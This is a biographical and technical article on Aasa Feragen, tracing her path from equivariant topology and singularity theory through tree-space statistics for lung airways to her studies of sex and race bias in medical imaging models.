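# Aasa Feragen: career and work from geometric statistics to trustworthy medical AI

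## Mathematical training and academic posts

Aasa Feragen is a mathematician who works on artificial intelligence for medical images. She is a full professor at DTU Compute, the Department of Applied Mathematics and Computer Science at the Technical University of Denmark (DTU), in Lyngby, north of Copenhagen. Her research combines machine learning, mathematics and healthcare, according to TrustMind's *Aasa Feragen*. Much of it concerns how far a user can trust a model: how uncertain its answers are, how to explain them, and whether it treats different groups of people fairly. Ingeniøren's *Aasa Feragen*, a speaker biography from a Danish engineering newspaper, emphasizes "the ways in which AI can go wrong".

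She was program chair of the medical imaging conferences MIDL (2019), IPMI (2021) and MICCAI (2024), and general co-chair of the machine learning conference EurIPS in 2025. The university's research database, DTU Orbit, lists her as main supervisor of five doctoral projects that began in 2025, the last of which is due to end in September 2028.

Her training was in something quite different: topology, the study of those properties of shapes that survive bending and stretching.

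### Helsinki and the symmetries of spaces

Feragen earned a master's degree in mathematics in 2005 and a doctorate in topology in 2010, both at the University of Helsinki, according to DTU Compute. Her thesis, *Topological stability through tame retractions*, is dated 2009 and listed in *Annales Academiæ Scientiarum Fennicæ* as number 154 in the Finnish Academy of Science and Letters' dissertation series, so it was probably printed shortly before she received the degree.

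Helsinki had a tradition in the theory of transformation groups, the mathematics of symmetries acting on spaces. Sören Illman, a professor there until 2011, spent much of his career on it and supervised seven doctoral theses, most of them in the field. His obituary, Academia Scientiarum Fennica's *Sören Illman* (2024), records this but names none of the seven. Erik Elfving, one of the obituary's two writers, had proved the results that Feragen set out to extend in her first paper.

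Describing that paper requires a few definitions. A group here is a collection of transformations that includes doing nothing, the reverse of each member, and the result of carrying out any two members in succession. The rotations of a disc about its centre form a group. A group G acts on a space X when each g in G carries each point x to a point gx, and applying h and then g has the same effect as applying the combined transformation gh. X is then called a G-space. The orbit of a point is the set of points to which the group can carry it. On the disc, the orbits are the circles around the centre and the centre itself. Shrinking each orbit to a single point gives the orbit space, which for the disc is a line segment with one point for each distance from the centre.

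A map f between two G-spaces is equivariant if f(gx) = g f(x) for every g and x. For example, the map that halves each point's distance from the centre of the disc is equivariant, because rotating and then shrinking gives the same result as shrinking and then rotating. Pushing every point a centimetre to the right is not equivariant, because the direction "right" does not turn with the disc.

Spaces are easier to handle inside a vector space, where there are straight lines and averages. A classical theorem of Wojdysławski embeds any metrizable space, meaning one whose topology comes from a distance, in a vector space as a closed subset of a convex set. When a group G acts on the space, making it a G-space, the vector space should also carry an action of G by linear maps, and the embedding should be equivariant. The disc with its rotations already meets these conditions, since it lies in the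 plane and every rotation is a linear map of the plane. Sergey Antonyan had proved that such an embedding always exists for G-spaces with a distance that the group preserves. But his theorem gave too little information about the space around the embedded copy when the group is not compact, as with the translations of a line, which can move a point arbitrarily far away.

Actions of such groups can have orbits that no distance on the orbit space can distinguish. For example, when a circle is rotated repeatedly by an irrational fraction of a full turn, every orbit comes arbitrarily close to every point of the circle. Feragen rules this out in *Equivariant embedding of metrizable G-spaces in linear G-spaces* by assuming that the action is proper, meaning that any two points have neighbourhoods such that the elements of G moving one neighbourhood to overlap the other form a set with compact closure.

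In the theorem, G is any Lie group (a group whose elements vary smoothly, as rotations do with their angle), and X is any metrizable space with a proper action of G and a metrizable orbit space. Then X embeds equivariantly in a vector space on which G acts linearly, as a closed subset of a convex set C that G maps to itself. Some neighbourhood of X in C is also preserved by G and has a proper action and a metrizable orbit space. Feragen removed the conditions that Elfving had first needed and later weakened, which were that X be locally compact, separable and finite-dimensional, with only finitely many types of orbit.

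The clause about the neighbourhood is the hard part to prove. Linear maps fix the origin, so the whole group fixes it, and if the group is not compact, its action cannot be proper there. The proof therefore has to keep the image of X away from the origin. It covers X with countably many tubes around orbits; on the disc, a tube is the ring that a short piece of radius sweeps out as it turns. Each tube maps equivariantly into a linear space and misses the origin. Cutoff functions combine these maps into one defined on all of X, and one further coordinate records which orbit each point belongs to.

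As a corollary, Feragen showed that the retraction property and the extension property are equivalent for a space Y of this class. Y has the retraction property, which makes it an equivariant neighbourhood retract, if, whenever it is a closed subset of a larger space of the class, some region around it has an equivariant retraction onto Y, a map that sends the region onto Y and leaves the points of Y fixed. Y has the extension property if any equivariant map into Y from a closed part A of another space extends equivariantly to some region around A. The extension property follows from the retraction property by placing Y inside the convex set C. Convexity lets the map extend to a region around A with values in C, and close to A the retraction brings those values back into Y. A second corollary is that every such space is equivalent, up to equivariant deformation, to one built by gluing together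 simple cells.

The paper appeared in the *Proceedings of the American Mathematical Society* in 2008, and a related extension theorem for locally compact groups followed in 2010, according to MaRDI portal's *Aasa Feragen*. Mathematicians still work on these questions. For example, *Equivariant homotopy dense subsets in the realm of uniform G-ANR spaces* (2026) treats a version of the same retracts that depends on the distance used.

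### Maps that keep their form

Her thesis turned from spaces to the maps between them, though retractions remained the main tool. *Structural stability of attractor-repellor endomorphisms with singularities* (2008) defines a map as stable if every map close enough to it turns into it after a change of coordinates in source and target. Smooth stability requires these coordinate changes to be smooth, while topological stability requires only that they be continuous, with continuous inverses. For example, f(x) = x² folds the line at zero. If it is disturbed slightly to x² + εx, completing the square gives (x + ε/2)² − ε²/4, which is the same fold moved a little sideways in the source and a little down in the target. The map x³ is neither smoothly nor topologically stable, because x³ − εx rises, falls and rises again near zero when ε is small and positive, and no continuous change of coordinates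 can remove those turns.

In the early 1950s Hassler Whitney asked whether stable maps are dense, meaning that any smooth map can be made stable by an arbitrarily small adjustment. For smooth stability, the answer depends on the dimensions of the two spaces. For topological stability, John Mather used René Thom's isotopy lemmas to prove that the answer is yes, as *Around the topological classification problem of polynomial maps* (2025) recounts. Mather's theorem is less useful for studying a particular map, because outside the favourable dimensions the theory's conditions are very hard to work out explicitly, and a map can be topologically stable without meeting them. *Old and new results on density of stable mappings* (2022) gives these two problems as the motive for a 1995 book by Andrew du Plessis and Terry Wall, from which Feragen's work starts.

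In *Topological stability through extremely tame retractions*, Feragen (2012) works with germs, which describe how a map behaves arbitrarily close to one point. An unfolding F of a germ f adds parameters t, and setting t = 0 gives back f. If F is smoothly stable, then f is smoothly stable exactly when there are smooth retractions r and s, from the enlarged source and target to the original ones, with f∘r = s∘F.

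For example, the fold's unfolding F(x, t) = (x² + tx, t) admits the retractions r(x, t) = x + t/2 and s(y, t) = y + t²/4, and both sides of the equation equal (x + t/2)². The germ x³ also has a smoothly stable unfolding, (x³ + tx, t), but no smooth pair r and s exists for it because x³ is not stable.

Ideally, one could replace "smooth" with "continuous" throughout and obtain a test for topological stability. Nobody knew whether this works, because a merely continuous pair might exist for a germ that is not topologically stable. Du Plessis and Wall had therefore singled out "extremely tame" retractions, which are continuous and have enough additional geometric structure to guarantee that f is topologically stable. These are difficult to construct. Feragen surveyed her own constructions and carried them out for certain germs in two families, the E- and Z-series. A typical member of the E-series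 is x³ + λxy²ᵖ + y³ᵖ, with p greater than 1 and λ not zero. The result is a sufficient condition with worked cases, and it does not decide the matter for every germ.

Symmetry became important again when local constructions had to fit together into a global one. In *The structure of groups of multigerm equivalences*, Feragen and du Plessis (2011) studied the pairs of coordinate changes, one in the source and one in the target, that leave a given germ unchanged. These pairs form a very large group. Feragen and du Plessis proved that, for a broad class of germs, this group contains an essentially unique compact group that carries all the information needed for gluing. They also covered the case where several source points map to the same target point. The compact group is often tiny. For the E-series germ above, it has two elements, the identity and a second element that depends on p. When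 p is even, the second element reverses y. When p is odd, it reverses both x and y, which negates the germ's value, and a change of sign in the target undoes that.

### Aarhus, Copenhagen and Lyngby

Feragen did the research for that joint paper as a guest of the mathematics department at Aarhus University, where du Plessis worked. VIAF's *Feragen, Aasa 1981-*, a library authority record, also lists Aarhus among her affiliations. Feragen and du Plessis acknowledged funding from the Magnus Ehrnrooth Foundation and from the Centre for Stochastic Geometry and Advanced Bioimaging, which the Villum Foundation financed. A bioimaging centre is an unusual sponsor for a paper on singularities, and it may have introduced her to medical imaging.

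By August 2011 she was at DIKU, the computer science department of the University of Copenhagen. On 15 August she lectured at a summer school on the island of Bornholm. Her slides, *Statistical analysis of geometric trees* (Feragen, 2011), carry the DIKU address and already deal with the branching airways of the lung. She still had that address in October 2014.

By January 2023 she was professor of medical image analysis at DTU. She gave her inaugural lecture on 27 January, on why technical specialists should take part in debates about AI's role in society. By then she had stopped publishing in pure topology. Her last paper of that kind in the MaRDI portal's incomplete list is the 2012 stability article, and the later papers are mostly on geometry and statistics. She still worked with group actions, since renumbering the nodes of a network is also a group action, and the Pioneer Centre for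 AI's page *Aasa Feragen* lists a later machine learning paper, *Interpreting Equivariant Representations*.

### Medical images and trained models

Medical image analysis uses computation to get measurements or diagnoses from scans. A computer stores an X-ray as a flat grid of numerical brightness values, and a CT or MRI scan as a three-dimensional stack of such grids. Some programs classify a whole image, for instance as showing pneumonia or not. Others segment the image, marking every point that belongs to an organ or a tumour, or measure something, such as the size of a fetus in an ultrasound picture.

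Most current programs of this kind learn from examples. Researchers collect scans x₁, …, xₙ and attach to each a label yᵢ, the answer that the program ought to give, usually from a doctor's reading or a later diagnosis. The model is a function f with a great many adjustable numbers θ, often millions. A loss function ℓ measures how far each output is from its label, and training searches for values of θ that make the average loss small:

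(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(xᵢ; θ), yᵢ).

The computer starts with arbitrary values, works out which small change to each would lower the loss, makes those changes, and repeats this many thousands of times. The procedure doesn't define a lung or a tumour for the model, so the model can learn any pattern in the numbers that lowers the loss.

A low loss on the training scans is little evidence that a model will work on new ones, because a model with millions of adjustable numbers can memorise its training data. Researchers therefore set some labelled scans aside before training and use them only for the final test. They have to divide the scans by patient, not by image, because two scans of the same chest are so alike that a model could pass by recognising the person. If all the scans come from one hospital, the test doesn't show whether the model will work at another with different machines and patients.

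If 100 of 1,000 test patients are ill, a model that calls everyone healthy is right 90 percent of the time but detects no disease. Researchers therefore also report sensitivity, the share of ill patients that the model detects, and specificity, the share of healthy patients that it correctly identifies as healthy. Overall accuracy can also hide differences between groups. If a model is right for 95 percent of the 900 men in a test set and 70 percent of the 100 women, its overall accuracy is 92.5 percent.

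## Statistics on airway trees and networks

Early in her 2011 lecture on Bornholm, Feragen asked what the average human airway tree looks like and answered, "Nobody knows!" The airways begin with the trachea, which splits into one main bronchus for each lung. These split into branches for the lobes, and the branching continues for many generations. A program can trace the branches in a CT scan, but it misses some and marks others that don't exist, especially in patients with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), which narrows the airways. An average tree, and a measure of how much healthy trees differ from it, would help researchers tell an unusual but healthy lung from a diseased one.

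### Comparing trees that branch differently

Trees cannot be averaged simply by describing each branch with numbers, listing the branches in a fixed order and averaging the lists, because a small difference in where the branches attach can change the order. One of Feragen's slides gives the example of two similar-looking trees with the lists (a, b, c, d, e) and (a, d, f, e, c). An entry-by-entry average would blend b with d and c with f, although c and d occur in both trees.

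Tree edit distance (TED), the classical alternative, can compare trees with different branching patterns. It allows three operations (removing, adding or deforming a branch), and the distance between two trees is the smallest total change needed to turn one into the other. But many paths between two trees can involve the same total change. Suppose two trees differ only in two branches, each 1 cm longer in the second tree. Lengthening one branch and then the other gives a total change of 1 + 1 = 2 cm, and so does any way of alternating between them in small steps. Halfway along the first path, one branch has its full new length and the other is unchanged, while halfway along another path, each has grown by half a centimetre. The average of two trees should lie halfway along a shortest path between them, so TED gives infinitely many averages.

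In *Towards a theory of statistical tree-shape analysis* (2012), Feragen and four coauthors proposed a different distance, the quotient Euclidean distance (QED). The coauthors were Pechin Lo, Mads Nielsen and François Lauze at DIKU, and Marleen de Bruijne, who worked both there and at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam. They start from one large template tree in which every node splits in two. Each branch e of a real tree gets a vector xₑ containing the coordinates of a few points along it, and a template branch that the real tree lacks gets the zero vector. Together, these vectors make one point x in a Euclidean space.

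Some trees correspond to several points of that space. For example, a tree with a single branch of length a, stored in a template with two branches, can be either (a, 0) or (0, a). Feragen and colleagues glue together all points that represent the same tree. In the resulting tree-space, each point is one tree. A path may run in a straight line to a glued point, then continue from any of its other copies without adding length. The distance between two trees is the length of the shortest such path. Along it, an inner branch can shrink to nothing and a different one can grow in its place, so the branching pattern changes continuously.

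QED measures the straight pieces with the Euclidean formula √(Σ ‖xₑ − yₑ‖²). Using the plain sum Σ ‖xₑ − yₑ‖ on the same glued space gives TED. In the example of the two growing branches, QED has only one shortest path, the diagonal of length √2, along which both branches grow together. The midpoint of this path is the only average.

The two distances can also lead to different matches between branches. For example, two trees may each have a stem with side branches of lengths c and d on opposite sides, separated by a piece of stem of length e, but with the side branches in opposite orders along the stem. One route between the trees shrinks the piece of stem to zero and grows it back with the order reversed, which has length 2e under both distances. The other removes both side branches and grows them again, which has length 2(c + d) under TED and 2√(c² + d²) under QED. With c = 3, d = 4 and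 e = 6, the first route has length 12, and the second has length 14 under TED but 10 under QED. The shorter route therefore matches the side branches under TED but replaces them with new ones under QED. In general, the shortest routes under TED change the inner structure of a tree more readily.

### The mean in tree-space

In a space without addition, one can still define an average through distances. The mean of x₁, …, xₙ, often called the Fréchet mean, is the point m that minimises

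f(m) = Σ d(xᵢ, m)².

For numbers on a line this gives the ordinary average. In other spaces there may be several minimising points.

Feragen and colleagues proved that, under QED, almost every tree has a neighbourhood in which any set of trees has exactly one mean. The proof relies on the curvature of such a neighbourhood, where a triangle made of shortest paths is never fatter than a flat triangle with sides of the same lengths. Two trees there therefore have only one shortest path between them, and the squared distance to a fixed tree is strictly convex along any shortest path, meaning that its graph curves upwards everywhere. The mean minimises the sum of these squared distances, which is also strictly convex and so has at most one lowest point. Under TED, every neighbourhood, however small, contains trees joined by more than one shortest path.

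The neighbourhoods can be very small, though, and may contain little besides trees with the template's full branching pattern. Allowing only certain branching patterns makes the neighbourhoods larger. Feragen and colleagues conjectured, but did not prove, that means are unique for almost all data sets, however far apart the trees are.

The other weakness is that the distance is hard to compute. The branches of a tree in three dimensions have no natural left-to-right order, so the distance has to be the smallest over all orderings. For TED this problem is NP-complete, meaning no known method stays fast as the trees grow, and Feragen and colleagues expected the same of QED. *Clustering Tree-structured Data on Manifold* (2015) also lists the amount of computation QED requires as a concern. For airways, Feragen and colleagues used an approximation that allows one change of branching pattern in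 each lobe.

They computed a QED mean of the upper airways of 14 people. It had the expected branches, whereas a mean from an existing TED method lacked the upper lobe branches on both sides because one of the 14 trees lacked them. The demonstration was small and judged by eye, and the TED method used for comparison always picks the simplest edit path.

The problem is much easier when every tree has the same named endpoints, or leaves, because one can then use a tree-space that Louis Billera, Susan Holmes and Karen Vogtmann built in 2001 for evolutionary trees. In this space, any two trees have a unique shortest path between them, and any finite set of trees has a unique mean.

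The smallest interesting case has three leaves, a, b and c, and records only the length of the single inner branch. That branch can group a with b, a with c, or b with c, and each grouping gives a half-line of possible lengths. At length zero the three groupings become the same tree, so the space consists of three half-lines joined at one point, and any path from one half-line to another passes through that point.

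Put one data point on each half-line, at distance 1 from the junction. For a candidate mean at distance t along the first half-line,

f(t) = (1 − t)² + 2(1 + t)² = 3 + 2t + 3t²,

which is smallest at t = 0. By symmetry the mean is the junction. Now move the first data point out to distance s. The sum becomes (s − t)² + 2(1 + t)², and its minimum is at t = (s − 2)/3 if s is greater than 2, and at the junction otherwise. Moving the point to 1.5 therefore leaves the mean where it was, and moving it to 3 shifts the mean by only 1/3. On an ordinary line the same two moves would shift the mean by 1/6 and 2/3. Statisticians call such a mean sticky. Two groups of trees can differ and still have the same mean, so it is worth comparing their spread as well.

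### Airway trees in COPD

*Tree-space statistics and approximations for large-scale analysis of anatomical trees* (Feragen, Owen and colleagues, 2013) applied the labelled tree-space to 8,016 airway trees. The trees came from repeated CT scans of 1,692 people in a national lung cancer screening trial, 842 of whom had COPD. Megan Owen, then at the University of Waterloo, had earlier worked with Scott Provan to develop a fast algorithm for finding shortest paths in this space. A program labelled 20 standard branches in each tree, and the team cut off everything beyond them. This reduced trees of 100 to 500 branches to about 40, which probably discarded relevant information.

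To compare COPD patients with healthy people, the team took one airway tree per person and measured the distance between the two group means. They then shuffled people between the groups 1,000 times, measuring the distance each time. No shuffle gave a distance as large as the real one, so the p-value was about 0.001, the lowest that 1,000 shuffles can give. Women and men differed just as clearly. The COPD result depended on computing the means properly. A quicker approximation, which used the most central of the 8,016 trees as each group's mean, gave the same tree for patients and healthy people, and therefore a p-value of 1. Tests of the groups' spread found a difference even with this approximation.

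A difference between group averages may not help diagnose individuals. Using half of the people, the team looked for the shortest path in tree-space that best separated the groups, then classified the other half by their positions along it. This classified 55.3 percent correctly, compared with about 50 percent if everyone had been called healthy. The trees at the COPD end of the path had unusually long branches, most likely because the tracing program had missed side branches in the diseased lungs. Part of the difference between the groups may therefore come from the measurement rather than the anatomy.

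Feragen, Owen and de Bruijne were also among the twelve contributors to *Quantification and visualization of variation in anatomical trees* (Amenta, Datar and colleagues, 2014), which compared 300 people with COPD and 300 without to locate the differences within the lung. The mean shape differed for the whole tree (p = 0.001) and for the right lung (p = 0.002), but not detectably for the lower lobe of the left lung (p = 0.55). Tests on single branches showed relatively fewer differences than tests on whole subtrees, which supports treating the tree as one object.

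The other 2013 study needed no labels and could use the full trees. It used a kernel, a function that scores how similar two objects are, with the score equal to the inner product of two vectors, one for each object. Standard classification methods can then work with the scores alone. Feragen, who by then was also affiliated with two Max Planck institutes in Tübingen, developed the kernel with Karsten Borgwardt, de Bruijne and others.

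*Geometric tree kernels*, by Feragen, Petersen and colleagues, describes each tree by the paths from its nodes to the root. The kernel compares every path in one tree with every path in the other, gives a high score to pairs with similar shapes, and adds up the scores. The data were airway trees from 1,966 people in a national lung cancer screening trial, and each tree had 222 branches on average. The paper gives the number of people with COPD as 980 in the text but 893 in one caption, so labelling everyone healthy would be correct for 50 to 55 percent of them. The researchers trained a classifier on 90 percent of the people and tested it on the rest, repeating this ten times.

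The team expected the tracing program to find fewer branches in sick lungs, so they included a kernel that uses only the number of branches. They also combined it with each of the other kernels to see whether those added information beyond the branch count.

| What the kernel compares | Accuracy alone | Accuracy with branch count added |
|---|---|---|
| Number of branches | 63.3% | – |
| Shape of the paths to the root | 64.9% | 68.2% |
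| Position and wall thickness of each branch | 64.4% | 66.5% |
| Branching pattern without shape | 62.6% | 63.4% |
| Average wall thickness in four generations of branches | 60.3% | 63.3% |

Counting branches was nearly as accurate as any other single method. Adding shape to the count raised accuracy by about five percentage points, while adding only the branching pattern hardly helped, so shape carries information about the disease beyond the number of branches found. An accuracy of 68 percent is still far too low for diagnosis. The best kernel took almost seven hours to process the 1,966 trees, while a simplified version took under five minutes and reached 61.8 percent accuracy on its own.

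### Why some kernels fail on curved spaces

Kernels of this kind have a drawback that Feragen and colleagues point out in the tree-space study: they cannot produce a tree as an answer, such as an average. It would be natural to try to combine the two approaches by building a kernel from distances in tree-space. The most popular kernel for ordinary vectors is the Gaussian kernel,

k(x, y) = exp(−λ d(x, y)²),

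where the positive number λ sets how quickly similarity fades with distance. One could simply insert the length of the shortest path, or geodesic, as d.

Feragen, Lauze and Søren Hauberg of DTU Compute, who had already worked together on average trees, proved in *Geodesic Exponential Kernels* (2014) that this works for every λ only if the space is flat. Otherwise, the kernel k is not positive definite for some λ. Positive definiteness means that for any points xᵢ and numbers cᵢ, the sum Σ cᵢcⱼk(xᵢ, xⱼ) over all pairs i and j is never negative. This must hold if k(x, y) is the inner product of vectors φ(x) and φ(y), because the sum is then the squared length of the vector Σ cᵢφ(xᵢ).

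The three half-lines are enough to break this rule. Take the points at distance 1 on each half-line with c = 1, and the junction with c = −3. With λ = 0.1, the sum is

12 + 6 exp(−0.4) − 18 exp(−0.1) ≈ −0.27.

No vector has a negative squared length, so the Gaussian kernel is not an inner product here.

The general proof uses a theorem of Isaac Schoenberg. If the Gaussian kernel is positive definite for every λ, the whole space fits inside a flat vector space, possibly of infinite dimension, with all distances unchanged. Shortest paths then become straight lines and every triangle becomes a flat triangle, so the original space must be flat. The three half-lines cannot fit inside a flat space in this way. Their junction lies halfway between points A and B on two of the lines, and also halfway between A and the point C on the third. In a flat space, B and C would therefore be the same point,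 but the distance between them is 2.

Under the theorem, a particular λ may still work for a particular data set, but users cannot choose λ freely to suit the data, as they normally do with the Gaussian kernel.

The Laplacian kernel, exp(−λ d(x, y)), uses the distance without squaring it and is less restrictive. For the same four points and λ, the sum is about 0.63, and the kernel is positive definite on the three half-lines for every λ. It also works on spheres and on hyperbolic spaces, which are curved the opposite way, but not with tree edit distance. Feragen and colleagues checked the sphere case using image features, scaled to lie on a sphere, from a 1934 painting by Le Corbusier. The matrix of Gaussian scores had negative eigenvalues, a sign that the kernel is not positive definite, and the matrix of Laplacian scores had none.

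The kernels in the COPD study are unaffected because they apply the Gaussian formula to coordinates in ordinary space, not to distances in tree-space. Still, Feragen, Lauze and Hauberg concluded that researchers should develop methods that work directly in the curved space.

### Networks without labels

Feragen applied that approach to networks with Anna Calissano and Simone Vantini of the Politecnico di Milano. In *Populations of unlabelled networks* (2023), they study collections in which each data point is a whole network and the nodes of one have no given counterparts in another, such as the route networks of different airlines.

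A computer stores a network with n nodes as an n × n table x, in which entry (i, j) is the strength of the link from node i to node j and the diagonal holds the weights of the nodes. The numbering is arbitrary. Renumbering the nodes with a permutation matrix t turns x into tᵀxt, and these renumberings form a group that acts on the space of tables. A network without labels is an orbit of this action, and graph space is the orbit space. The distance between two networks is the smallest one over all renumberings,

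d([x], [y]) = min ‖tᵀxt − y‖,

where t runs over the whole group. For ten nodes there are already 3,628,800 renumberings.

Two different renumberings can be equally good, and then the mean is not unique. Consider a network with a hub of weight 10 and two outer nodes of weights 3 and 1, each with a link of strength 2 to the hub. A second network has the same hub, but its outer nodes both have weight 2 and their links have strengths 3 and 1. The distance is the same whichever outer node of the second network is matched with the heavier outer node of the first. The two matchings give different means, one in which the heavier outer node has the stronger link and one in which it has the weaker link.

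Calissano and colleagues proved that pairs of networks with two shortest paths between them occur arbitrarily close to certain networks, so the curvature of graph space has no upper limit. They conjectured that, under strong enough assumptions, almost all pairs have a unique shortest path, as Feragen and Tom Nye showed for unlabelled trees in 2020. But they chose statistics that do not require uniqueness. Their algorithm renumbers every network to fit the current estimate as well as possible, computes the ordinary statistic from the renumbered tables, and repeats. It always stops after finitely many steps, but the result may be a local optimum rather than the best overall estimate.

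The same procedure gives a version of principal components, the directions in which the data vary most. In Calissano's example on the social networks of baboon groups, the first component accounts for 24 percent of the variation and reflects how many animals are isolated. The second accounts for 14 percent and reflects how dense the network is.

Brijnesh Jain and Klaus Obermayer had introduced graph space in 2009. *A geometric framework for statistics on trees* (Feragen, Nielsen and colleagues, 2011) had rejected it for most medical images because a zero in the table means a missing link. When an airway branch shrinks to nothing, its two ends should merge, but in graph space the tree splits in two. The model is reasonable for airline routes or friendships, where a link that falls to zero no longer exists.

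Calissano has since returned to the principal components with other collaborators. In *Barycentric subspace analysis of network-valued data*, Maignant, Pennec and colleagues (2025) argue that components built from directions are hard to interpret. They instead describe the data relative to a few reference networks. To make this computable, they treat two networks as the same whenever their tables have the same eigenvalues. Renumbering never changes the eigenvalues, but some networks with different structures also share them, so the method cannot distinguish those networks.

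## Research on bias in medical AI

Feragen studies algorithmic bias, which is a systematic difference in how well or how favourably a model treats different groups of people. When a model makes more mistakes for women than for men, the cause may be the patients' bodies, the training data, or the labels that researchers use to count the mistakes. The airway studies had a similar problem, because some of the difference between diseased and healthy lungs may have come from the tracing program rather than the anatomy.

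Her early collaborators in this work were Melanie Ganz, of DIKU and the Copenhagen hospital Rigshospitalet, and Sune Holm, an ethicist at the University of Copenhagen. *Assessing Bias in Medical AI* (Ganz, Holm and Feragen, 2021) discusses a chest X-ray study in which other researchers trained models on varying shares of women. For pneumothorax, in which air outside the lung makes it collapse, the model trained only on women worked best for women but still worked better on men. Ganz and colleagues suggested that this was because breast tissue hides part of the lungs.

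Their other case is depression. Men answer diagnostic questionnaires differently when they expect a diagnosis to lead to significant treatment, so some depressed men probably never get a diagnosis. A model trained on existing diagnoses would learn to miss these men, and testing it against the same diagnoses would not reveal the error.

Ganz and colleagues asked whether a gap that comes from anatomy is unfair or just bad luck. They pointed out that people often feel obliged to compensate for natural disadvantages, which could mean developing better imaging for women. Making the model worse for men would produce equality without helping anyone. They recommended that developers report results separately for vulnerable groups. *One Size Fits None* (2025) supports this advice with evidence from three clinical tasks that gaps between groups are common and that overall figures often hide them.

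### Women and men in brain scans and chest X-rays

Eike Petersen of DTU Compute led the group's first large experiment, on Alzheimer's disease. One coauthor, Maria Luise da Costa Zemsch, had already written a master's thesis on bias in public data sets for detecting the disease, according to DTU Compute's *Popular scientific communication*.

In *Feature robustness and sex differences in medical imaging* (2022), Petersen, Feragen and colleagues used MRI scans of 335 people with Alzheimer's and 648 healthy people from a public dataset. They drew sets of 379 people to train and validate models, varying the share of women from 0 to 100 percent in steps of 25 points. In every set, 34.1 percent of the people had Alzheimer's. They tested the models on groups of 100 people, balanced by sex and diagnosis. A harder test used 514 people with mild cognitive impairment, 254 of whom developed Alzheimer's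 within five years.

They compared logistic regression with a neural network. The logistic regression computed a weighted sum of four numbers (age, the volume inside the skull, and the volumes of two brain regions that shrink in Alzheimer's) and turned it into a probability. The neural network had 337,000 adjustable parameters and learned from the whole three-dimensional scan. The main measure was AUROC, the probability that a model gives a randomly chosen ill patient a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy person. It is 0.5 for random guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

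The share of women in the training data made no detectable difference to the 125 logistic regression models. The 50 neural networks tended to improve for both sexes as that share rose. If only representation mattered, replacing men with women should have helped women and harmed men. Only three of the networks' eight trends were statistically significant, all in the test on mild impairment: AUROC for men (p = 0.005), accuracy for men (p = 0.019) and accuracy for women (p = 0.021). All the networks were tested on the same 514 people, and their training sets overlapped, so the p-values are weak evidence about other patients.

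Petersen and colleagues suggested, but did not test, that women in the collection may have been diagnosed at an earlier stage of the disease, which could make their scans more useful for training. The simple model was also significantly more accurate than the network, though a larger training set might change that.

Nina Weng, also at DTU, then led a direct test of the breast-tissue explanation. *Are Sex-based Physiological Differences the Cause of Gender Bias* (Weng, Bigdeli and colleagues, 2023) used two public collections of chest X-rays, NIH (112,120 images of 30,850 patients) and CheXpert (190,299 images of 64,224 patients). Some patients had more than a hundred images, so the team kept one per patient. Where possible, they chose an image labelled as showing the disease, because the label "no finding" is often wrong. They trained separate models for each disease on training sets that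 were 0, 50 or 100 percent women, and repeated this with ten different splits of the data.

For pneumothorax, the models trained on NIH data worked better on men regardless of the share of women in the training set, while those trained on CheXpert showed the opposite pattern. A fixed difference between male and female bodies should have favoured the same sex in both datasets.

The team then cropped off the lower two fifths of every image, leaving only the part above the breasts. Performance fell slightly for both sexes, and the gap remained. Cropping also removes part of the lungs, so it does not perfectly isolate the effect of breast tissue. But another experiment also suggested that breast tissue does not explain the gap. When the team trained pneumothorax models on one collection and tested them on the other, large gaps appeared only in tests on NIH images, whichever collection was used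 for training. Weng and colleagues concluded that unknown features of the data sets were the main cause.

Chest drains, the tubes doctors insert to treat a pneumothorax, are one possible cause. *Slicing Through Bias* (2024) found that in both collections, models were more likely to miss a pneumothorax in patients without a drain. This is an example of shortcut learning, in which a model relies on a cue that predicts the label in its training data but is not a sign of the disease itself. Relying on drains could produce a gap between the sexes if drains are more common in one sex's images.

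Later work also suggests that sex gaps depend on the data set. *Race and gender differences in medical imaging models* (Lotfinia, Truhn and colleagues, 2026) tested 117 chest X-ray models and found significant sex differences in AUROC in only one data set.

### Raising the worse-served group

Researchers often define fairness as equal performance across groups. *Fair Machine Learning in Healthcare* (2022) describes two common versions. Equal opportunity requires the same sensitivity in every group, and equalized odds also requires the same false positive rate, the share of healthy patients whom the model classifies as ill. A developer can meet either requirement by levelling down, which means making the model worse for the group it serves best. If the best achievable accuracy is 95 percent for men and 85 percent for women, the only way to equalize them is to lower the figure for men.

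Petersen, Holm and colleagues (2023), in *The path toward equal performance in medical machine learning*, ask how to level up instead. They start from a standard decomposition of a model's average squared error within a group:

error = squared bias + variance + irreducible error.

Bias is the gap between the best possible prediction and the average prediction of models trained on many samples. Variance is how much the predictions change from one training sample to another. The irreducible error remains even with unlimited data and an ideal model, because the image does not fully determine the outcome.

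Adding patients from an underrepresented group can reduce the bias and variance for that group, but not the irreducible error. A model can still work well for a small group if the signs of a disease are the same in everyone, because it can learn them from the majority. The decomposition could also explain the odd Alzheimer's result. If scans relate to disease in the same way in both sexes but less noisily in women, replacing men with women in the training data reduces the variance for everyone.

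The irreducible error can be larger in one group because the measurements are worse, as with abdominal ultrasound in obese patients, or because something unmeasured matters more, such as fluctuating hormone levels in women. Petersen and colleagues also gave breast tissue in chest X-rays as an example, but the cropping experiment made it doubtful a month later. *Fairboard* (Ruffle, Mohinta and colleagues, 2026) supports their general point. It found that clinical factors such as tumour grade predicted segmentation accuracy better than the choice of model architecture did.

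The remedy therefore depends on the cause. If a flexible model has too few examples from a group, developers can add more or use a simpler model. If the same image implies different risks in two groups, they can train separate models or add a measurement that accounts for the difference. If the images of one group are less informative, that group needs better images or another kind of test. Petersen and colleagues cite a dermatology study in which further training on images with biopsy-confirmed labels greatly reduced the performance gap between skin colours. They concede that finding the cause in a given case remains unsolved.

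Some gaps may be quicker to fix, by changing the threshold that turns a model's score into a diagnosis. Lowering the threshold detects more ill patients but also causes more false alarms. Petersen and colleagues left such error rates aside because developers can reduce one by accepting more of the other. Lotfinia and colleagues found no significant race gap in AUROC in any of their 117 models at either of the two hospitals with data on race. At a shared threshold, however, the false positive rate differed significantly between racial groups in 107 models at one hospital, with a median difference of 12 per 100 images without the finding, and in 54 models at the other, with a median of 6. Separate thresholds for each group might narrow these gaps without new data or retraining, although Lotfinia and colleagues did not test that.

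### Blindness to sex and race

Another proposal is to prevent the model from encoding any information about a patient's demographic group. It is based on findings that networks can learn to recognise a patient's race from a chest X-ray even when doctors cannot, and that networks trained only to detect disease also encode demographic information. Such a network could rely on a link between group and diagnosis that exists in its training data but not at another hospital. Two patients with the same condition might then get different predictions because of their race.

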